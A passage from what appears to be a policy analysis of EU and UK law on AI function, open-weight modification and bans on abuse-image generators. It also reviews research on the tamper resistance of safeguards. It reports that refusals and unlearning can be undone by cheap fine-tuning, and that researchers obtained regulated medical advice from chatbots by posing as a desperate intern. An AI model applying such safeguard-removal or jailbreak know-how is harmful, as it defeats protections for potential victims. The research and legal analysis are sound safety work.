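That is enough to count as a general-purpose model, and the threshold for modifiers is a third of it, or 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose the Lyon firm fine-tunes this model to screen CVs, using 10 million tokens of past applications and hiring decisions. At a thousand tokens each, that would be 10,000 applications. The fine-tuning takes

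6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations,

which is one 500,000th of the threshold. To reach the threshold the firm would need 5 trillion tokens, or 5 billion applications of that length, more than ten for every person in the EU.

The firm therefore falls far below the one-third threshold for the model rules. European rules for high-risk systems can still apply in full to whoever sells or uses the fine-tuned model as a hiring tool, because those rules don't depend on computing power.

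The test measures how much work a modifier did. That is a reasonable way to decide whether the result is a new model that needs its own documentation, but a poor indicator of whether the model has a new function. Even modifiers who cross the threshold have to document only their own changes and the new training data, although they take on heavier duties if the original model had systemic risk.

The test is also more flexible than a fixed one-third compute threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Computing power is one indication of such a change, but not the only possible one. A small but dangerous modification could in principle qualify, though the Commission's summary mentions only the one-third figure.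 The guidelines also don't say whether a series of small modifications counts together.

For changes below the threshold, Orrick finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must keep the model's documentation accurate. That duty seems to stay with the original provider unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. But modifiers have no duty to tell the original provider what they changed. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports and audits from modifiers. That could work for a company with a few hundred paying customers. A developer that publishes weights would struggle to enforce such terms against strangers, and could lose the open-source exemption by adding them, because the exemption allows only limited restrictions for safety.

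### When nobody declares the function

The problem is harder when a provider declares no regulated purpose but customers use the product for one. For example, a company might sell an office assistant "for all your work" without mentioning recruitment, knowing that some customers will use it to compare job applicants.

Lawyers disagreed about this case. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance says that such a provider could distinguish between intending a use and merely not preventing it. If that distinction were enough, providers of general-purpose systems could avoid the high-risk rules by saying nothing.

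Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote them. The exclusion must be clear, concrete and consistent across everything the provider publishes.

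A provider can still avoid high-risk status by properly excluding high-risk uses. A customer that then builds a CV-screening tool on the system changes its purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. Either way, some company is responsible for the hiring use. This is a sensible approach to general-purpose systems because it stops the two companies from each claiming that the other is responsible.

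However, the guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published in May 2026 and opened to comments until 23 July. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance software. Even the final version will not bind the courts. The presumption also covers only AI systems, not models on their own. It could apply to Moonshot's own chat service but would not make the published weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a high-risk system.

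A declared purpose is also little help when a use develops gradually. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Personnel staff still rank candidates themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some start asking it to compare candidates' skills and experience systematically. No one decides to deploy a recruitment system, so it is unclear whether the company has changed the assistant's intended purpose and, if so, when. A university has a similar problem if its teachers use an assistant to write sample answers and then grade students against them by hand.

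A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the CEE Legal Matters article, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls the provision a "massive time bomb" because a single employee who uses AI to screen CVs, in breach of company policy, might turn an unsuspecting employer into a provider.

CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers, and asks the Commission to clarify when everyday use of an assistant becomes a high-risk purpose. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which its paper appears, and companies that sell or use such software have an interest in a high threshold, but the ambiguity is real. Under a high threshold, however, an employer could let software pick its shortlists for years without anyone testing it for bias,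 as long as nobody wrote the practice down. The Commission's employment examples suggest a workable line between organising what applicants have submitted and comparing or scoring the applicants. By that test, the use in CERRE's example would become high-risk once the assistant started comparing applicants.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make the question even harder. An agent with access to a company's files and email might start evaluating staff because this helps with a broader goal a manager gave it. CERRE points out that Article 25 fits this case badly, because the purpose emerges from the system's behaviour and not from anyone's decision to deploy it. CERRE asks for guidance on dividing responsibility between the agent's provider and the company using it. It also suggests that, where a system already classed as high-risk changes slowly, authorities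 might periodically check whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

### Medical advice without a medical claim

Medical-device law has relied on makers' claims for much longer than AI law has, and it has a similar gap. In the EU, a manufacturer defines a device's intended purpose through its label, instructions and sales material. In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intention from labels, advertising and other outward evidence. A company that sells a general chatbot, makes no medical claims and tells users to consult a doctor can argue that it hasn't made a medical device.

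American law also exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, making it somewhat more lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation. The exemption covers only software that supports professionals, so a product designed to diagnose patients directly does not qualify.

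Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether general chatbots would stay within the exemption. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's open-weight Llama 3 instructions based on the FDA's criteria, then clinical scenarios to respond to. Both models gave only permitted advice on preventive care, but in time-critical emergencies both readily gave the specific direction that the FDA would expect from a regulated device. The researchers could also get such advice by posing as a desperate medical intern.

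Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. The experiment measured what the models wrote, not whether the advice harmed or helped anyone. But it shows how far a system's function can differ from its declared purpose without fine-tuning. Both models performed a medical use without their developers having to claim one, and under a test based on claims, the advice alone would not make either model a medical device.

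The AI Act doesn't close this gap. Its product-safety route covers medical software only if device law does, and device law's coverage again depends on the maker's claims. Health care is not one of the eight areas in Annex III, although the list includes some related uses, such as prioritising emergency calls and pricing health insurance. The Commission's presumption about unexcluded uses therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that tells someone with chest pain what to take.

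Regulators could instead classify software by what it does. The objection is that nearly every capable language model will answer a medical question, so these models would become medical devices, and their developers would need clinical evidence for products used mostly for other tasks, such as writing emails. A narrower rule might apply only once a company knows that many people rely on its system for medical advice. That would suit a chatbot company, which can see how people use its service, but not a developer that only publishes weights and can't see how they are used. Legislators can also regulate the service rather than the model, as Illinois did in 2025 when it restricted AI therapy.

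### Limiting a model to its stated purpose

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose a much stricter rule in *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024). They start from purpose limitation, a principle of European data protection law under which an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose cannot freely use it for another. For example, a hospital cannot simply hand its patient records to an insurer. But if the hospital trains a model on those records, the model may not count as personal data, and the principle may stop applying just when the information has become most useful to others.

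Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose applying purpose limitation to the model itself. Whoever trains a model would have to state its purpose, and using it for anything else would be unlawful. They are particularly concerned about models being reused to score insurance risks and screen job applicants. The AI Act, by contrast, lets people change a system's purpose if they accept the duties that come with the new one.

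Laws of this kind are hard to apply to general-purpose models. A developer could declare that Kimi K3.1 Pro is for "processing text", which would permit almost any use. Requiring a more specific purpose would forbid most of the uses that make the model valuable. Buytaert gave up on drug-style approval for AI for a similar reason. The farmers who diagnose cassava disease on their phones and the hospital that fine-tunes a model to draft discharge letters both depend on being able to use a model for a purpose its original developer didn't specify.

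Open weights also create a practical problem for restricting AI by purpose, because the developer can't check how people use downloaded copies. If the law held the developer responsible anyway, the only safe choice would be not to publish the weights, so the rule would in effect ban open release. If the law held only users responsible, it would apply to the same lawful firms that Article 25 already covers, but it would prohibit uses instead of imposing safety duties.

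The proposal is more convincing for specialised models trained on sensitive data. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect signs of depression in recordings of patients' voices. The model has a clear purpose, and few people outside medicine have a legitimate need for it. But an insurer or employer could use it to reject applicants without seeing their medical records. A rule that confined the model to clinical care would prevent little innovation, and most insurers would obey it. The hospital would also have a good reason to keep the weights private.

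## Laws that ban making or adapting a tool for a purpose

In 2026, legislators in the UK and the EU passed outright bans on tools such as image models adapted to produce sexual images of children. A company has to describe what its hiring software does in order to sell it, but someone who adapts a model to produce these images has no reason to write down its purpose and would ignore a duty to document it. The bans apply to people who adapt a tool as well as to those who build one from scratch, and the EU's also applies to some developers who never intended the forbidden use.

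### The UK offence for child abuse images

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing that someone has made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only parts of it took effect that June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

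Sections 73 and 74 contain parallel offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. On 25 August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked all three sections as prospective, meaning they had not come into force.

A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". A file of weights is information in electronic form, so a prosecutor would not have to show that the weights alone are a finished product. The definition also covers a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes what an existing model produces. Because the offence extends to facilitating, it might, read literally, cover a set of prompts or training images that someone prepared for the purpose.

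People could still lawfully keep an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, because it is not made or adapted to create abuse images. If someone fine-tunes that copy to create them, possessing the new file becomes an offence.

The possession offence matters for open weights because it applies to a copy on someone's own computer, where no developer or host can intervene. Police who found the adapted file on a laptop would have evidence of a crime even if they found no images. A person who received the file without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Those who possess or supply such a file also have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect, which would protect someone who downloaded a mislabelled model. Further defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the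 communications regulator. Adding safeguards does not give the maker of such a file a defence.

A host such as Hugging Face does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it, and promptly removed it or blocked access after finding out. This protects hosts that cannot inspect every upload, but gives them little legal reason to search for such files. Removal would depend largely on other people finding and reporting them.

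### The UK offence for fake intimate images

Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images of a person. The maximum sentence is three years. The section defines "thing" as section 72 does and gives hosts the same protection, but it does not make possession an offence.

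Prosecutors need to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made, adapted or supplied the thing for that use. They do not have to prove what the defendant privately intended. A court could presumably look at a file's name, the sample pictures shown with it, the images used to train it and the uploader's advice to users. A notice restricting an undressing app to "artistic purposes" would not help the defendant much if everything else about the app suggested it was made for the banned use.

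Someone can also give a tool a forbidden purpose by how they supply it. A seller who advertises an unmodified general image model for undressing colleagues in photos has supplied it for use as a generator and can be guilty under section 99. Section 72 is narrower in this respect, because its supply offence requires a thing that somebody made or adapted for abuse images.

Consent is relevant only as part of a defence. To use that defence, someone who makes a tool for producing fake nudes of real people must prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use on people who had not consented. A website could check consent by asking the person in the picture for identification and a live photograph, but someone who publishes weights cannot check it after the download.

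Fine-tuning a model at home for private use can also be an offence under section 99, which covers anyone who "adapts" a thing, whether or not they share it. The section doesn't cover someone who only downloads the finished file, but other law applies once they use it. Offences about creating fake intimate images took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*.

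Both sections also cover acts abroad by British nationals and companies. Company directors who consent to an offence or connive in it are guilty too. A foreigner who adapts a model in another country and uploads it anonymously is much harder to prosecute.

### The EU ban and unintended functions

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

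A new Article 5(1a), which Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces, limits who is in breach. A provider is in breach if generating the material is the system's intended purpose. A provider is also in breach, whatever the intended purpose, if three things are true:

1. The system's design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
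2. Users can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Article 5 goes well beyond intended function. A company could break the law if its image generator readily undresses people, even if its documentation mentions only landscapes and product photography. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would let a provider avoid a regulated purpose by clearly and consistently excluding it, but a written exclusion is unlikely to be enough under Article 5. Under the regulation's preamble, usage restrictions are one possible safeguard, but safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

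The result combines a function-level rule with a model-level rule. The forbidden function determines which outputs matter, but an inspector would have to test what the system can do and how well its safeguards work.

Purpose still determines whether a deployer is in breach, because the ban covers only deployers who use a system in order to create the forbidden material. This includes someone who bypasses the safeguards of a well-protected system to do so. It does not include a designer who uses a badly protected system to advertise furniture, or anyone who generates a forbidden image by accident.

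The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. As Jarovsky notes, the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million, but a small seller of undressing apps with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000. A large developer that neglected its safeguards can therefore be fined more than a small firm whose whole business is the forbidden use, although criminal law may add to the small firm's penalty.

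The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, generally has exclusive responsibility for enforcement when the same corporate group develops both the model and the system. A firm that builds an app on another company's open weights will usually answer to a national authority. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that, according to members of the European Parliament, some countries still lacked a proper enforcement framework days before the ban began.

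### Five actors under the new rules

A hypothetical case shows how the rules differ. A company publishes the weights of a general image model. A hobbyist fine-tunes it to remove people's clothes and uploads the new file to a host. A small firm builds the file into a paid app, and a university student runs it at home to make a nude image of a classmate. In the section 72 column, the hobbyist has instead adapted the model to produce child abuse images.

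| Actor | UK section 72 (child abuse images; not in force on 25 August 2026) | UK section 99 (fake intimate images) | EU Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general model | Not liable, because the model has no such purpose | Probably not liable, if a reasonable person would see a general tool | Liable if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards are inadequate, but only if the release counts as a system |
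| Hobbyist who adapts and uploads | Liable for adapting, possessing and supplying | Liable, unless they took all reasonable steps | Unclear: depends on whether the file is a system and the upload is commercial |
| Host | Not liable if unaware, provided it acts promptly once it knows | Same as section 72 | Probably not liable under Article 5; the EU's platform law applies |
| App seller | Liable | Liable, unless it took all reasonable steps | Liable as a provider |
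| User at home | Liable for possessing the adapted file | Not liable for possession; a separate offence covers creating the image | Probably exempt as a private user; national criminal law applies |

The app seller is the easiest party to act against under every rule, because it has a product, customers and a reason to advertise. The UK and EU rules differ most in how they treat the model's developer. The UK offences depend on what the developer made the model for, even if a court judges that purpose from external evidence. The EU ban can apply even to a developer who strongly objects to the use.

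Article 5 prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Storing someone else's file doesn't obviously fit any of these. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish digital rights site, Alexandersson (2026) expects the ban to affect hosts through the illegal-content rules in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission used that law to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps, according to its announcement *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

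Alexandersson also thinks that a private person who generates such an image on a home computer directly breaks the EU ban. That is hard to reconcile with the personal-use exemption from deployers' obligations, which remains in the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A lawyer might argue that the exemption doesn't cover the ban because a prohibition differs from an obligation. But national criminal law is a greater risk for the student, and Alexandersson mentions the Swedish offences of unlawful breach of privacy and defamation.

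### Whether weights count as a system

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain AI systems, and the Act generally treats systems and models as different things. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's scope provision, which lists AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, available on the legal site SpringLex, describes a model that developers can integrate into "downstream systems or applications". According to recital 97 of the original Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On this reading, the file the hobbyist uploaded falls outside Article 5 until somebody builds an app or another working tool around it.

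Some evidence supports a broader reading of Article 5. Article 2(12) removes the open-source exemption from systems that fall under Article 5, so legislators clearly expected the ban to cover some open releases. The preamble to the 2026 regulation also mentions open-source releases when it discusses how providers should correct misuse. A download that includes weights, software to run them and a simple interface looks much more like a system than a file of weights alone.

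Commentators have not settled the question either. Alexandersson writes that it is not obvious that the ban covers distributing weights, but later in the article calls it illegal to upload an add-on for undressing people. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, concludes that when someone deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, the law treats the result as a new system for which the modifier is liable. That rule would be sensible, but it's not clear that the Act contains it. Article 25, which treats some modifiers as providers, covers only high-risk systems, so someone who modifies an undressing model would have to fit the general definition of a provider instead.

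The hobbyist may have another defence. Under the AI Act, placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Unlike the firm selling the app, someone who uploads a file for fun, with no business behind it, could argue that this was not commercial.

The UK Act avoids both problems because it covers electronic information of any kind and applies even without commercial activity. EU legislators could similarly extend Article 5 to cover models adapted for a forbidden purpose.

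For now, providers have draft guidelines, which the Commission published on 2 December 2026 and opened to comments until 8 January 2027. They complement guidelines on the older prohibitions. Those earlier guidelines are non-binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the prohibitions authoritatively, so it could reject any position the Commission takes on weights.

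### Safeguards that users can remove

Even if a release of weights counts as a system, its developer complies by providing reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble suggests several, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse requests, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. The safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". The regulation doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear which modifications of open weights the safeguards must withstand.

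Suppose the developer in the invented case has published a separate filter that blocks nude images. Running the model without it hardly seems a significant modification, so the filter alone probably wouldn't be adequate.

If the developer has also trained the model to refuse requests to undress people, a user might need to fine-tune the model to undo that training. This could take very little computing power, as it did when the Lyon firm fine-tuned its model for hiring, but it greatly changes what the model will do. The case for calling a modification significant is strongest if the developer left sexual images out of the training data altogether, because somebody would then have to teach the model something new.

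The choice of measure could decide who is liable. If the law treats removing refusals as a minor change, the developer has to anticipate it and may not be able to publish the weights lawfully without much stronger safeguards. If the law treats it as a significant change, the developer can comply, and whoever removed the refusals bears any liability.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch written before legislators agreed the final text. They wanted liability to rest with those who remove safeguards, and opposed banning systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with "considerable effort". Effort is a better measure than computing power because it reflects how many people could produce the images. The effort required also changes over time. Removing a safeguard might take an expert a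 week in January and a beginner five minutes in March, after someone publishes a tool that automates it.

Under the preamble, corrective measures taken when such a tool appears need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system. This gives some leeway to developers who cannot recall old copies, and the preamble specifically mentions open-source releases. It gives no such explicit leeway for preventive measures, which must be "reasonable for the specific AI system".

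The UK defence of taking "all reasonable steps" raises a similar difficulty. A defendant who published weights could argue that nobody can control copies after release, so the law should expect only precautions taken beforehand. A prosecutor could reply that the reasonable step was not to publish. That reply is persuasive for a file whose main use is undressing people in images. It would go too far for a general image model, but that case should fail before the defence is needed, because a reasonable person would not regard the model as a generator of fake intimate images.

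### Arguments over the vague standard

Alexandersson objects that software can hardly determine whether the person in a picture has consented. He expects companies to block too much because the fines are so large, and fears that governments will later use the same controls against other content. He also warns that people may switch to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad, which is another form of the adaptability argument.

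The regulation creates a real risk that companies will block images it allows. The ban does not cover nude images of people who aren't identifiable, cartoonish depictions, consensual images or legitimate medical uses. But a company worried about a €35 million fine may find it easier to block all nudity than to distinguish permitted images from banned ones. If a system is intended for consensual intimate images, its safeguards should also include a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating consent.

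AlgorithmWatch worried mainly about open-source developers. Koever reports its view that making them liable for every conceivable misuse would hamper independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The final wording partly addresses this by requiring only reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament's earlier version would have exempted developers and users who had implemented "effective safety measures", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update*. Taken literally, that could have been harsher on open models, because a safeguard that users can remove is arguably not effective.

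The regulation's preamble defends the ban as a proportionate limit on free expression and business, partly because the standard for general systems is only "reasonable and adequate". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argues that removing images after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". A flexible standard that requires developers to match the state of the art becomes stricter as protection improves, whereas a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date. But under a flexible standard, a small developer can't be sure in advance whether its model complies.

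Other critics think the rules are too weak. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Manipulated images of eight members were online at the time. On what the researchers call gateway sites, 22 members had a page with their name and a portrait or biography next to links to AI image tools.

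The results show that sellers of undressing tools depend on other businesses to find customers, but they were published in October 2026, before the ban applied, so they can't show whether the ban works. Shultz and colleagues want the EU rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They would also require hosts, app stores, payment companies and domain registrars to take precautions. Article 5 probably doesn't apply to a page of links, because the page is not an AI system. Section 99 might apply, because its definition of a generator includes a service that facilitates the creation of fake intimate images.

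## Experiments on how far open weights can be redirected

Under the EU's ban on undressing tools, the developer of a general image model may escape liability if users need a "significant technical modification" to get the forbidden images. The size of the modification needed depends on whether the model can do the task but refuses, does it poorly, or can't do it at all.

### Three kinds of change

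Developers train most chatbots to refuse certain requests, but the ability to fulfill those requests stays in the weights. Removing refusals from an open-weight model takes few resources.

Drawing out an ability the model already has can take more work. A model trained on a large part of the internet can compare job applicants, but its comparisons may be inconsistent or fail to reflect what a particular employer wants. The software firm in Lyon would fine-tune the model on past hiring decisions to make its comparisons more reliable.

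Adding knowledge the model lacks is harder. If the training data contained almost nothing about a subject, someone has to find suitable material, prepare it and train the model on it for long enough. Developers can influence how hard this is before they release the weights, so most attempts to limit what open models can be adapted to do have focused on keeping knowledge out of them.

This approach can't work for hiring. Ranking applicants requires reading, summarising and comparing, and a developer could not leave those abilities out of a model without ruining it for nearly every other use. The experiments matter more for functions that depend on specialised knowledge, such as designing a pathogen.

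### Safeguards added after training

Tamper resistance is how much data, computing power and skill it takes to undo a safeguard in weights that others hold. Researchers measure it by fine-tuning a protected model on the forbidden subject, as an attacker would, and recording how much training it takes to restore the ability. They count the training in tokens or in steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

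Many of the safeguards researchers have tested are forms of unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose certain knowledge. Casper and colleagues found that when people other than the inventors tested these methods, even the best withstood only several hundred steps of further training. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse some of them. This is probably because unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge without erasing it, so a little further training recovers it.

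Lawful modifiers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can have this effect. The Lyon firm might therefore sell a hiring tool that is more likely to help with dangerous requests than the model it downloaded.

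### Deep Ignorance

If knowledge is so hard to remove from a model, a developer might do better to leave it out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering the training data, which means deleting documents on an unwanted subject before training begins. They chose biology that could be relevant to weapons. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, they used WMDP-Bio, a public test covering subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, and a collection of 24,453 related scientific documents.

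The filter had two stages. The researchers first had a language model extract a list of technical terms from those documents, then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then be used to identify harmless documents among the rest so that they were kept too.

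The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the unfiltered data for one. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document with at least two listed terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. For a milder version, they used the classifier in the final phase and deleted only about 5% of that phase's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

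The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of subjects such as law, history and everyday physics, but much worse on the biology test. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options and guess, the filtered models did no better than chance. This precaution was necessary because always choosing the longest answer on the original test gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

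The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the collection of biology documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, as a lawful firm might. The filtered models gained no biology knowledge from this, while the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working. Filtering may therefore be especially useful against accidents, because someone modifying a model for honest purposes has no reason to teach it the missing subject.

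The filtering protects less well against a determined attacker. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report that the four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and estimate from this that a single run costs about $50. They treat 305 million tokens as enough to restore the lost performance, and conclude that anyone with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, far below the European Commission's one-third threshold for modifiers.

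O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think the data could be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, although they also cover subjects besides biology. Dangerous material should also be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. This is plausible, but they did not test how good an attacker's data would have to be.

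### What the filter did not stop

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them when they are supplied in a text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of another language model and gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each one. The models did well on this open-book test. A developer who publishes weights cannot prevent people from connecting the model to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers, so the filter protects only against what the model can do from memory.

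Circuit breaking, which is applied after training and disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models worse at using the passages. It also complemented the filter in some other tests. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. This argument is good for a single fact but weaker for a project that requires finding, understanding and combining hundreds of papers. Human experts search the literature in their own field better than beginners do, and a model with no background in biology might have the same disadvantage as a beginner. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

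O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models on false biology, in the hope that false information would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the scientific documents with errors, then added these versions to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and in many cases it raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

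### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make versions that did not refuse requests and were as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They then compared these versions with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

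The altered versions were less capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach that level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase open models' capabilities in biology, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

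The study is valuable because it tested what the model could become, not just the version OpenAI planned to publish. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and a better attack might have produced a more capable model. The conclusion also depended on the open models available in August 2025. Open models have since become much better at hacking, so the result can't be assumed to hold for newer ones. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could add up to a serious danger even if each adds little. Buytaert's test for blocking a release has the same weakness.

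One of their findings seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. OpenAI's o4-mini, trained without this reduction, performed about as well as gpt-oss on general tests, so the researchers expected it to do better in biology. It did not, and they concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect.

Halving the data on a subject is very different from trying to remove it. Suppose 200 documents in the training data explain a certain laboratory method. Halving leaves 100, which may be plenty for a large model to learn from, while a filter that catches 99% leaves two. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. The finding is good evidence that a modest reduction achieves little, but it provides almost no evidence about thorough filtering. A regulator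 would also learn very little from a developer's statement that it had "filtered" its data, which could describe either approach.

### Experiments in 2026

Several groups tested filtering again in 2026, on smaller models than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because small models can learn enough medicine for researchers to measure the effect of filtering.

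The researchers compared deleting whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing only the words and phrases worked much better. At the largest size, a model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were deleted. The models trained without the medical words and phrases scored close to chance on two medical exams. They lost a little ability in biology, but none that the researchers could detect in other subjects. Undoing this filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a leading unlearning method.

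The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because the models that worry governments are much larger than those tested. According to Maiwald and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. It belongs to a line of research on concentrating risky knowledge in a small part of a model during training. A developer could then publish the weights without that part and keep the complete model for trusted users.

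Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied models that process protein sequences instead of language. Biologists use such models to predict how proteins behave, and developers often publish the weights. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without proteins from viruses. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them, especially the larger models, and left performance on other proteins mostly unchanged. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the average performance, with computing costs of less than $80 even for the largest model.

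The argument that a lack of data will hold attackers back is hard to apply here, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. The researchers suggest that it may be necessary to control access to the models or to the data needed to train them for dangerous tasks. Controlling the data would be another measure that relies on law-abiding people and organisations, such as the scientific databases that store it.

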